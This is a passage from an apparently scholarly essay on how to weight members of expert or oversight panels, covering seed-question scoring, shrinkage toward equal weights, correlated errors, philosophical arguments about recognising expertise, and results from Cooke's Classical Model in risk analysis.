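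### Weights from an estimated accuracy

The simplest approach is to put the seed score straight into the log-odds formula. An overseer who gets 20 out of 20 then has an infinite weight and overrules everyone else on every later question. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that when accuracies have to be estimated, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. An organiser can get a best rule only by assuming something, before seeing the scores, about how accuracies are distributed.

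They describe that assumption with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. An overseer who gets k of m seeds right then has the weight

w = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

This treats each overseer as having already answered α questions correctly and β wrongly. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, α and β are both 1. With 20 seeds, A has 18 correct answers and a weight of 1.85, while each of the others has 12 correct answers and a weight of 0.37, so A still decides alone.

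Suppose instead that the organiser expects accuracies to cluster around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then α = 55.5 and β = 18.5, equivalent to 74 imaginary earlier answers. A's weight becomes 1.28 and each of the others gets 0.94, so the same scores now produce a simple majority vote, in which any three overseers can outvote the other two. If the overseers kept scoring 90% and 60%, it would take about 65 seeds before A had more influence than anyone else and about 450 before A decided alone. Long before then, the organiser should have noticed that the overseers differ far more than expected.

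Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their formula did best at every number of seeds when given the correct distribution of accuracies. With fewer than about 60 seeds per person, putting raw scores into the log-odds formula did worse than using a cruder weight, the seed score minus one half. The cruder weight can't take full advantage of a single outstanding judge, but it stays finite even when a judge gets every seed right by luck.

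### Shared mistakes

Log-odds weights count each verdict as separate evidence. For example, three overseers who learned from the same manual might always give the same verdict and be right 70% of the time, while a fourth works independently and is right 80% of the time. The three have a combined weight of 2.54 and the fourth has 1.39, so the panel follows the three and is right 70% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose judgments are correlated into a bloc, with one weight based on the bloc's accuracy. The three would then have a combined weight of 0.85, so the panel would follow the fourth overseer and be right 80% of the time.

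Real overlap is usually partial. For J equally accurate judges who give numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the number of independent judges who would be worth as much:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. However many judges join, this number stays below 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones.

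People's errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because some questions are hard for everyone. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, studied 85 forecasters answering 180 questions. Methods that assumed independence were overconfident, and a model that gave each question its own difficulty did better. An AI system's argument could likewise contain a flaw that almost nobody spots. If five overseers accepted it, their agreement would look like overwhelming evidence, even though it mostly reflected how hard the flaw was to spot.

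Correlation doesn't always favor equal weights. If B, C, D and E in the earlier example always agreed, a simple majority would always follow them and be right only 60% of the time, while weighting would still be right 90% of the time if A's skill carried over. Group size also matters. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a small group should consist mainly of the most accurate type of forecaster, but a large one should consist mainly of the type whose members share the fewest errors.

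Shapley and Grofman also construct a case that no system of weights handles well. One of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one, and the other two are usually right. A two-to-one majority is then good evidence, but a unanimous verdict must be wrong. Such extreme negative correlation is unlikely on a real panel, but the case shows how much the theorem relies on independence.

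Correcting for correlation requires enough data to estimate it. Five overseers have ten pairwise correlations, and 20 seeds may produce only a handful of errors shared by any given pair. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested correlation-based weights on panels of language models. On one dataset, the weights closed about a fifth of the gap between the accuracy of a majority vote and the accuracy independent judges would have reached, but on another they did worse than the majority vote. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* offers a compromise, which is to estimate each person's skill but use a single correlation for the whole panel. This method outperformed the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with short records.

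### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to choose weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast. When forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of their errors. These weights can't do worse than equal ones if the variances are known exactly, but they often do when the variances are estimated. The economists Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of this research and finds broad agreement that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 time series, an equally weighted average came third on the yearly series.

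Most explanations start from estimation error. If two forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% more. Estimated weights beat equal ones only if the first forecaster's estimated weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, and with ten past forecasts each, the standard error of that weight is about 0.15. On average, estimated weights beat equal weights only after a little over 20 past forecasts each. With more forecasters and correlated errors, there is more to estimate. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are.

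Equal weights are optimal exactly when the variance of a forecaster's errors, plus the covariances of those errors with all the others', adds up to the same total for every forecaster (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*). Forecasters can therefore differ in accuracy and still deserve equal weights, provided the less accurate ones share fewer errors with the rest.

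*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. It argues that in large samples, most of the variability in the usual comparisons between combinations comes from the forecasting models, and almost none from errors in estimating the weights. This variability can obscure the effect of even large differences in the weights, so on this account many comparisons couldn't have detected an advantage for better weights if there was one. Both explanations imply that organisers shouldn't expect much from weights that differ only modestly from equality.

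The puzzle is weaker evidence against weighting overseers than it first appears. Economic forecasting models often use much the same data and have similar accuracy, so weighting them differently gains little. There is more to gain on a panel where one person catches nearly every flawed argument and another misses half of them. Learned weights can also beat equal weights when there is enough data. The method that came second overall in the M4 forecasting competition combined nine standard models with weights learned across many series. An organiser with thousands of checked outputs may have enough data to do the same, but one with twenty old safety arguments does not.

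### Shrinking the weights towards equality

Organisers don't have to choose between the estimated weights and equal ones. They can blend the two:

new weight = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × estimated weight,

where n is the number of people and the estimated weights add up to one. Setting λ to 0 keeps the estimated weights, and setting it to 1 gives everyone the same weight. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Berend and Kontorovich's formula also shrinks the weights, through its imaginary earlier answers.

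In the five-overseer example, A's log-odds weight is 57.5% of the total. Moving the weights halfway towards equality cuts A's share to 39% and gives each of the others 15%. A's answer then prevails unless all four others disagree with it. The table shows how often each rule is right if the other four are each right 60% of the time.

| A's accuracy on targets | A decides alone | A prevails unless all four disagree | Simple majority |
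|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64% | 68% |

Shrinkage loses one percentage point if A's skill carries over completely and gains almost four if none of it does. The blended rule is the best of the three when A's accuracy on the targets is between about 0.69 and 0.84. This makes shrinkage a good choice for an organiser who is unsure how much of A's skill will carry over.

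Feng and colleagues choose λ by testing the blend on a later period than the one used to estimate the weights. They applied this to 13 predictors of how far US shares would outperform Treasury bills. For forecasts one month ahead, λ was usually close to 1, so the blend was close to a plain average. It was still more accurate than a forecast based on the historical average, while neither the estimated nor the equal weights were when used alone. λ fell at longer horizons, and at 12 and 24 months versions of the estimated weights performed best.

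Diebold and Shin's method, which Wang and colleagues describe, first drops some forecasters and then shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. The Classical Model's cut-off also drops people, but the model does not then shrink the remaining weights towards equality.

Shrinkage deals with luck in the seed scores more easily than with poor transfer. Suppose overseers' accuracies have the same mean and spread on seeds and targets. The best estimate of a person's accuracy on the targets is then roughly

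mean + transfer correlation × reliability × (seed score − mean).

Overseer A got 18 out of 20. With a mean of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.21, the estimate for A is 0.78 if transfer is perfect and 0.77 if the transfer correlation is 0.5. For an overseer who got 12 out of 20, the estimate is 0.72 with perfect transfer and 0.73 with a correlation of 0.5. More seeds raise the reliability but provide no information about the transfer correlation, so an organiser who picks λ by testing it on further seeds will shrink too little if the targets are different in kind.

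### Judging the judges

When there is no answer key, somebody might still have an opinion about who is good. At academic conferences, for instance, senior researchers decide how much to trust each review. Abramowitz and colleagues model this with reviewers, who vote, and chairs, who set the reviewers' weights and don't vote themselves. A chair estimates a reviewer's accuracy as the rate at which the two of them agree. If the chair is right with probability c and the reviewer with probability p, that rate is

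cp + (1 − c)(1 − p).

A chair who is right 60% of the time would agree with a 90% reviewer on 58% of cases and with a 60% reviewer on 52%. The gap between the reviewers shrinks from 30 points to 6, but the better reviewer still ranks higher. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that this order is preserved for any chair who does better than chance. In their example, five reviewers have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, and a vote using the true log-odds weights is right 90% of the time. A vote using weights based on agreement with the 60% chair is right 89.8% of the time, because the best reviewer's answer wins unless all four others disagree.

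The same arithmetic applies to an answer key that contains random errors. If the key is right on 90% of the seeds, an overseer who is right 90% of the time will score 82%, and one who is right 60% of the time will score 58%. These errors bring the weights closer together without changing their order, so seeds whose answers are only probably right are still somewhat useful.

Abramowitz and colleagues also ran simulations in which everyone's accuracy was drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. Five reviewers deciding by simple majority were right 89.7% of the time. Adding one chair raised this to 93.6%, and a second raised it only to 93.7%. But a chair often has to come from the existing panel, which leaves one fewer reviewer. Four reviewers and a chair were right 91.3% of the time, slightly more often than five reviewers voting equally.

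But when the lowest possible accuracy in the simulations was not 0.5, making one person the chair reduced accuracy in almost every case. If the chair might be worse than chance, they might give the good reviewers negative weights. If everyone is known to be fairly good, losing a vote lowers accuracy more than the weights raise it. A single chair did help when accuracies followed a bell curve with a middling average, or when high skill was rare.

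Two assumptions favor the chairs. The first is that each chair knows their exact rate of agreement with every reviewer, which in practice would take many shared cases to learn. The second is that chairs err independently of the reviewers. A chair who makes the same mistakes as some reviewers will agree with them more often and therefore give them extra weight.

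## Recognising expertise where nothing can be checked: the philosophical arguments

A chair can rank reviewers by agreement only if the chair has opinions worth comparing with theirs. Philosophers have asked what someone without such opinions can do. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this person a novice and the choice between two rival specialists the "novice/2-expert problem". Socrates already wonders in Plato's *Charmides* whether anybody can tell a real doctor from a pretender. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can have good grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other, without sharing those reasons. An organiser who weights panel members by their answers to seed questions relies on grounds of this kind.

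### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions. He suggests five sources of evidence a novice might use to judge who is an expert: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, though a well-coached speaker can imitate it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

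Counting the experts on each side works only if they don't simply repeat one another. Suppose a second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that this agreement should not change the novice's mind. It counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right. Levy doubts that a novice can tell whether this is so, since scientists properly rely on one another's work, and only someone who knows the field can see when they rely on it too much. Ratings and credentials have a similar weakness, because in Goldman's view they ultimately reflect agreement with whoever awards them.

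Bias is often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That is a good reason to prefer an independent expert to a company's, but it doesn't help when a whole field shares a bias.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. But relying on them seems to raise the original problem again, because someone who can't judge an astronomer's claims today presumably couldn't judge last year's claims either.

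### The eclipse

Goldman answers that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true. On the day, anybody in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. Goldman calls the claim "esoteric" for people in 2000 and "exoteric" for people in Santa Fe on that day in 2130. If someone keeps making claims that only experts can assess at the time, and these keep turning out to be true, novices can infer that the person knows something they don't.

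Repairs work in the same way. A car owner may not know what will fix the engine but can see whether it starts afterwards. Goldman adds that luck rarely explains such successes, because the expert has to pick one answer from a great many, as a doctor does when choosing among tens of thousands of medicines. This is a reason to prefer seed questions with many possible answers, since anyone can guess half of all yes-or-no questions correctly on average.

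The argument works well for judgments that can be checked later, but it doesn't help someone who must decide now whether to believe an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130. That person can use the astronomer's record on past eclipses, together with a reason to think the same method will still work in 2130. The regular motion of the sun and moon provides that reason. A good record of predicting elections is weaker evidence about future ones, because parties and voters change.

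Much the same applies when a check is possible but expensive. The novice can't check the claim until somebody pays for the check, and then the novice can see the result. But some expensive checks don't produce a result a novice can assess. If a second specialist reviews the first one's work, the novice still has to decide whether to trust the second specialist.

Levy argues that Goldman's criteria only extend people's existing trust to new sources, so they can't help anyone who starts by trusting the wrong people. This objection is weakest against records like an astronomer's eclipse predictions, because people can see an eclipse without already trusting astronomers. But such records are often unavailable. Goldman's example is a juror, who can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman suggests that people with proven records can vouch for others or train them, which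 would extend some trust to people who have no record of their own.

Even perfect records can make a group less accurate if its members use them while still forming their opinions. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated scientists trying to work out how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, and all of them could see how well everyone had predicted earlier tosses. In one version they learned only from their own tosses, and in the other they also moved towards the average opinion of the scientists with the best records. The second group ended up less accurate, and its members' trust was a poorer guide to who was accurate, because the group settled too early on a few people's opinions. An organiser can avoid this by collecting every judgment before anyone sees the others, then applying the weights.

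### Cognitive islands

Goldman's solution requires that outsiders can eventually see who was right. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen considers subjects where they never can. Anybody can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, so Nguyen calls axe-throwing an "obvious" domain. Particle physics is "subtle", because outsiders can't tell good work from bad. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and outsiders can see that reactors run. A subtle domain with no such link to an obvious one is a "cognitive island", where only an expert can recognise an expert. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and art.

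The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded from this that only people who don't need moral advice can tell who is good at giving it. Nguyen answers that most people are somewhere between being unable to judge advice and not needing it. For example, someone may find on reflection that a colleague's arguments often seem better than their own. That is a reason to think the colleague knows more, even though the person had to use their own judgment to reach that conclusion.

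The person's own judgment may be bad, and Abramowitz and colleagues' formula for chairs shows what can go wrong if it is. The formula gives the rate at which two people agree on yes-or-no questions if they err independently.

| Adviser is right | Agreement with a chair who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with a chair who is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 58% | 42% |
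| 60% of the time | 52% | 48% |
| 20% of the time | 44% | 56% |

The first chair agrees most with the best adviser, and the second with the worst. If each then adopts that adviser's opinions, the first chair's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% and the second's falls from 40% to 20%. Nguyen calls the second outcome a "runaway echo chamber". It can happen to a diligent, sincere person who starts with poor judgment and has no outside way to test it.

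Computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, described by Nguyen, suggest that trusting everybody equally does not solve the problem by itself. In these models, people let everyone influence them without first filtering for reliability. This helps only when confident people tend to be right. Otherwise it spreads whichever beliefs people hold most stubbornly. The models concern beliefs spreading through a population, so they provide little evidence about a single vote with equal weights.

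Nguyen also distinguishes finding an expert for oneself from finding a test of expertise that everyone accepts, which Nguyen calls a "public license". The organiser of a panel needs a public license. On an island, people with different views will choose different experts, so Nguyen thinks that no universal public license is possible there as long as people disagree substantially. This is a serious problem for any scheme that uses the opinions of respected judges as its answer key, because whoever picks the judges largely determines the weights.

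Questions whose answers come late or are expensive to get are not islands in Nguyen's sense if outsiders can eventually read the result. Some come close, as in Nguyen's example of high finance before the mortgage crash, a "cognitive swamp" where tests existed but were so obscure that outsiders could hardly use them. Some questions with no agreed answer still have a true one that no accepted test can reach, and Nguyen's argument applies to them in full. Others may have no true answer, in which case there are no errors to compound and the organiser has to ask whose preferences should count.

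### McGrath's missing check

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that moral questions have right answers and that some people may be better than others at finding them, but she doubts whether we can identify those people. In a podcast interview, Pierson and Gibert's *Sarah McGrath*, she compares moral philosophers with weather apps. A person can find out which app is more reliable by going outside to see whether it is raining. Peter Singer judges actions by their consequences and Christine Korsgaard follows Kant, but a person has to rely on their own moral judgment to decide which philosopher is more reliable.

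Singer has suggested some qualifications for a moral expert: logical skill, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories, relevant factual knowledge and time to think. McGrath objects that attentive undergraduates could meet this standard after an introductory course. Philosophy professors meet it easily and still disagree, so some of them must be wrong. The same objection applies to a panel chosen by credentials alone.

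McGrath thinks people get some feedback on moral questions. Unrest in a society may be evidence of injustice, and a breakthrough that brought moral philosophers into agreement would make it easier to tell who the experts are. A person may also notice that, after past disagreements, they usually came to accept a friend's view. This gives the friend a track record, judged by the person's own later opinions. The record is some evidence of the friend's reliability, but a person whom a friend had gradually talked into worse views would notice the same pattern.

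Other philosophers defend moral expertise more directly. Sliwa argues that relying on someone's word is no more problematic in morality than elsewhere, and McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, agrees that there is no difference in principle. McGrath accepts this too, so their arguments don't answer her question about how to find the experts. The book chapter *Epistemic Problems of Moral Testimony* comes closer to answering it. According to the chapter, people who lack moral knowledge can still identify those who have it if they have a "theory of error", meaning some grasp of why another person might be better placed to know.

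*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) shows how such a theory might work. McGrath had conceded that abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade skewed their opponents' moral judgment. They didn't need a test of moral accuracy for this, because money distorts people's judgment on other subjects too. Sherman adds other defects, such as dogmatism, factual mistakes and resistance to new ideas. A defect should count against someone only if it is uncontroversial among people who have considered it, the person accused of it would probably concede the point on reflection, and there is an explanation of why they hadn't noticed it. Sherman then asks which view prevails among the people without these defects.

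This resembles a cut-off followed by equal weights. It excludes people for reasons that most of the others would accept, and it doesn't rank those who remain. But Sherman tests it on same-sex marriage and gender equality, and finds that the better-placed judges probably share Sherman's own views. Opponents would surely draw up a different list of defects. An organiser using this method should therefore get the panel to agree on the list before anyone knows whom it will exclude.

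### From checkable to uncheckable claims

Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) proposes, half in jest, finding the economists who believed in an early date for the settlement of the Americas ("pre-Clovis settlement") when that idea was unpopular, and investing in whatever they recommend. If reasoning ability exists, people who could find the truth in a confused debate about archaeology should also be able to find it in one about the economy.

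Success on checkable questions is evidence of expertise on uncheckable ones only if whatever produced the success also applies to the uncheckable ones. That needs an argument, because checkable questions are seldom a random sample of a subject. They tend to have clear terms and plenty of data, and people who often learn the answers have had a chance to improve. The main exception is when questions can be checked but doing so is expensive, because an organiser can then choose at random which ones to check.

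One reason a good record on checkable questions might carry over to uncheckable ones is that both can draw on the same knowledge. An astronomer who understands orbits can predict eclipses nobody has seen yet. Someone who had memorised a table of eclipse dates would do just as well on questions the table covered, but could not answer any others. Goldman's definition of an expert includes skill with new questions for this reason, and good seed questions should test that skill too.

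A shared method can connect more questions than shared facts can. Nguyen imagines someone who is generally a good moral judge but often misses racial insensitivity. This person trusts a friend's opinion about it because the friend judges well on the moral questions they can both assess. Nguyen points out that this assumes the parts of morality are connected. This is a bridging argument inside a cognitive island. It lets a person extend trust from one part of the island to another, but the first step still depends on the person's own judgment.

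Of the possible links between a person's record on checkable questions and their reliability on uncheckable ones, care probably applies to the most subjects but gives the weakest assurance. Someone who checks each step of a calculation may also check each step of an argument about policy, but will miss a mistake that takes special knowledge to see. They may also be careful only when they expect to be checked.

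In Cooke and Goossens's examples of the teachers and the Dutch weather forecasters, skill depended on the kind of question. This favours narrow links between particular kinds of question over a general ability to be right. An organiser who believes in such a link can test it on two sets of checkable questions. For instance, if care is supposed to connect them, people who catch false citations should also tend to catch faulty calculations. Finding no such tendency would count against the link, while finding one would support it only for checkable questions.

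### Whose values count

Pierson and Gibert discuss the boards that decide whether medical research is ethical. Suppose a board of five is considering a study on children. Two members have excellent records at predicting side effects, and the other three have poor ones.

| Member | Expected serious reactions per 1,000 children | Highest number the member would accept | Verdict | Weight from record on side effects |
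|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Reject | 0.35 |
| B | 2 | 1 | Reject | 0.35 |
| C | 4 | 5 | Approve | 0.10 |
| D | 4 | 5 | Approve | 0.10 |
| E | 4 | 5 | Approve | 0.10 |

The board approves the study by three votes to two under equal weights, but performance weighting puts 70% of the weight on rejection. A and B reject the study even though they think it is safer than the other three members do, because they tolerate less risk. Weighting them by their skill at predicting side effects has also given their risk tolerance more influence.

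The board can avoid this by estimating the risk and setting the limit separately. The weighted estimate of the risk is 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 = 2.6 reactions per 1,000. In an equal vote on the limit, three of the five members choose 5. The study therefore passes, because the best available estimate of the risk is below the limit chosen by the majority.

People with good factual records should arguably have more say over the limit as well. If moral questions have right answers, as McGrath believes, some limits are better than others and some people may be better at finding them. Sherman's argument also implies that serious factual errors can corrupt a person's moral judgment. A member who wildly misunderstands what a serious reaction does to a child may choose a bad limit as a result.

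But a record on side effects doesn't measure how well anyone weighs a child's safety against the benefits of research. Testing that directly would require knowing the right answers, and Cholbi argues in later work that the conditions for moral expertise depend on which moral theory is true. Choosing a test would then mean taking sides in the dispute. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the common unease about moral deference as unease about deferring to an equal. If the board has no reason to think any member is better than the others at setting limits, equal weights are the natural choice.

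Even a proven moral expert might not be entitled to decide. McGrath distinguishes the authority physicists have because they know more about physics from political authority, a right to decide that needs some other basis, such as consent. The difference matters most for boards like this one, which can stop a study. An ethics consultant who only gives advice needs less political authority. When a judgment expresses only a preference, it can't be accurate or inaccurate, so giving some people's judgments extra weight just puts their wishes ahead of others'.

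The case against weighting is therefore stronger wherever an organiser can separate facts from values. A factual record may justify asking badly misinformed members to learn the facts before they vote on the limit, but it doesn't justify giving A three and a half times as much say as C. In some judgments, facts and values are hard to separate. Pierson says that review boards disagree about which studies pose only "minimal risk", a term that combines an estimate of harm with a view about how much harm is small. Even equal votes give no say to anybody outside the panel, so they won't reveal whether the parents of the children in the study would set a lower limit than the board's five members.

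## The record of expert panels in risk analysis

It takes evidence to establish how often a good record carries over to new questions, and risk analysts have the most experience to go on. By 2006 they had used Cooke's method on 45 panels for clients who reviewed and accepted the results. Cooke and Goossens gathered the answers in the TU Delft database, which holds about 67,000 probability distributions on subjects including crane failures, share options and bacteria in chickens. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses another 49 panels from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

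### Reactors, volcanoes and ice sheets

In the 1990s, the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked panels of experts about the effects of a reactor accident, such as how far a radioactive cloud would spread and how much radioactive material would end up in farm animals. Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights for seven of these panels. They scored both sets of pooled answers on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights.

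| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Statistical accuracy, performance weights | Statistical accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Uptake by animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Internal radiation dose | 8 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
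| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The official studies weighted experts equally because their organisers had chosen them to represent different interested groups. For both kinds of deposition, the equal-weight pools gave ranges that fitted the true values very badly. The figure for dry deposition may exaggerate the problem, since 13 of the 14 true values were above the pool's medians, and a single shared surprise could cause that. Weighting experts by their record didn't help the soil panel, because all four of its experts did badly.

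A volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat erupted on and off from 1995, and the authorities used the Classical Model to support decisions for more than twenty years. In an early panel of 11 experts with eight seeds, one expert received all the weight. The performance-weighted pool was only slightly better calibrated than the equal-weight pool, at 0.66 against 0.53, but more than twice as informative. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, says that Willy Aspinall, who worked on Montserrat, prefers a cut-off low enough to keep every expert rather than give one person all the weight. Cooke thinks this conflicts with the theory behind the cut-off but concedes that it has worked well.

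The World Health Organization's study of food-borne disease, from 2011 to 2013, was much larger, with 72 experts on 134 overlapping panels. They estimated how much of the harm from various hazards comes through food. A 2018 panel of 20 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels, using 16 seed questions. Nobody will know the answers to its long-range questions for decades.

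### What the weights changed in the Great Lakes

Rothlisberger and colleagues asked a panel of experts what the Great Lakes would be worth to people if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species through the St. Lawrence Seaway. Nobody will ever be able to check the panel's answers. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes the study's method.

Nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions covered quantities in 2006, which included the weight of fish that commercial boats landed, the number of days people spent fishing for sport, and the costs to users of raw lake water. Official reports published after the interviews gave the true values. The target questions covered the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been in 2006 and 2025 without the invaders. Some seed and target questions differed only in whether the invaders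 were present, which is about as close as a seed question can get to an uncheckable one.

All nine experts had strong credentials, but their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Two of them received all the weight. The resulting pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.928 on the seed questions, compared with 0.044 for a pool that weighted all nine equally.

The weights changed the answers less than those scores might suggest. The two pools gave similar medians for the damage, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider. The performance-weighted pool's median loss was about $138 million a year, mostly from sport fishing, with a 5% chance that the sport-fishing loss alone exceeded $800 million. The choice of pool would have mattered little to a policymaker who wanted only a best estimate, but more to one worried about the worst cases. The performance-weighted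 pool, which had the narrower ranges, did better on the seed questions.

### When the targets became known

In two early studies, the organisers could wait until the answers to their target questions were known. One was a panel on Dutch office rents, which used 16 rent indices for four cities as seeds and also predicted the rents of 15 properties managed by an investment firm. The firm knew the actual rents a year later. Cooke's *Response to discussants* appears to contain the crucial comparison, in which weights set on the city indices are tested on the 15 properties.

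| Pool | Statistical accuracy on later rents | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.235 |
| Equal weights | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.030 |

The performance-weighted pool was better on both scores, but it consisted of a single portfolio manager. According to Cooke and Goossens, for eight of the 16 seed questions, dropping just that question would have changed the pool substantially.

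In the other study, option traders predicted at the end of each day the price at which the Amsterdam stock exchange would open the next morning. The seeds and targets were the same kind of question. Cooke took 20 of these prices, set weights on the first half and tested them on the second. Performance weights scored 0.70 for statistical accuracy against 0.50 for equal weights, and were about three times as informative. But the traders predicted the opening price no better than a simple historical average did. They judged their own uncertainty well, which raised their weights, but they had no useful information that the closing price didn't already reflect.

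Both results favor performance weighting, but they come from only two studies, and in both the targets were close to the seeds. Organisers often have to use seeds that are further from the targets. In a study of Dutch dikes, the seeds concerned water levels around 2 metres above a baseline, while the targets concerned levels above 3.5 metres. An expert who understands ordinary high water may not understand a catastrophic flood. In a study of space debris, the seeds themselves were unsuitable. Experts had to estimate how many tracked pieces of debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply to those questions.

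### Testing on seeds left out

Because the answers to target questions so rarely become known, nearly every other test of the method holds back some of the seed questions. Such tests show whether a record predicts answers to other checkable questions, but not to the targets.

Robert Clemen ran the first such test on 14 panels from the TU Delft database, removing one seed at a time and predicting it with weights from the remaining seeds. Performance weighting did better in nine panels, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng then used the same method on 28 panels and found a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant when they extended the test to 40 panels. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's scores and those in the database, so Lin and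 Cheng's program may have contained errors.

Cooke's main objection to these tests is that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. He gives the example of a coin that one expert says lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. Each expert's weight is proportional to the probability of the observed tosses under their view. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal, so the pooled probability of heads is 0.5.

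When the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favored heads has the better record on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the other's weight, so the pool's probability of heads rises to 0.68. The analyst then tests the pool on the missing tail, which it gave a probability of only 0.32. The reverse happens when the analyst removes a head. Together, these pools give the ten results only about 1% of the probability that a pool fixed at 0.5 gives them.

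The bias arises because removing a question always hurts the experts who answered it well. But in the coin example, weighting does some harm even without this bias. On fresh tosses of a fair coin, a pool that puts heads at 0.68 gives the actual outcome a typical probability of 0.47, compared with 0.5 for a pool that puts heads at 0.5. Removing one toss at a time makes this modest loss look severe.

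In real panels, a single seed can also change the weights a great deal. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, removed the 23 seeds one at a time from the nuclear panel on the spread of radioactive material through the air. One expert's share of the weight ranged from 41% to 100%, and another's from 0% to 59%.

In his own test, Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 seeds each and split each panel's seeds in half. He used each half to set the weights for predicting the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times if the comparisons were independent.

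Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split of the seed questions, which for ten seeds means 1,022 splits. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies, and its product of statistical accuracy and informativeness was typically more than twice as high. Its medians were also closer to the truth in 74% of about 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same answers many times, so the evidence is only as strong as 62 studies can provide.

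Colson and Cooke's 2017 analysis covers 33 later panels, which were generally better run and more alike in design. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when the same seeds set and tested the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seeds and tested them on the other 20%, performance weighting won in 26. Its average advantage in the product of the two scores fell from a factor of 3.36 to 1.44.

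Their results also depend on how they split the seeds.

| Share of seeds used to set weights | Panels where performance weighting was ahead, of 33 | Average ratio of its score to that of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.22 |
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |

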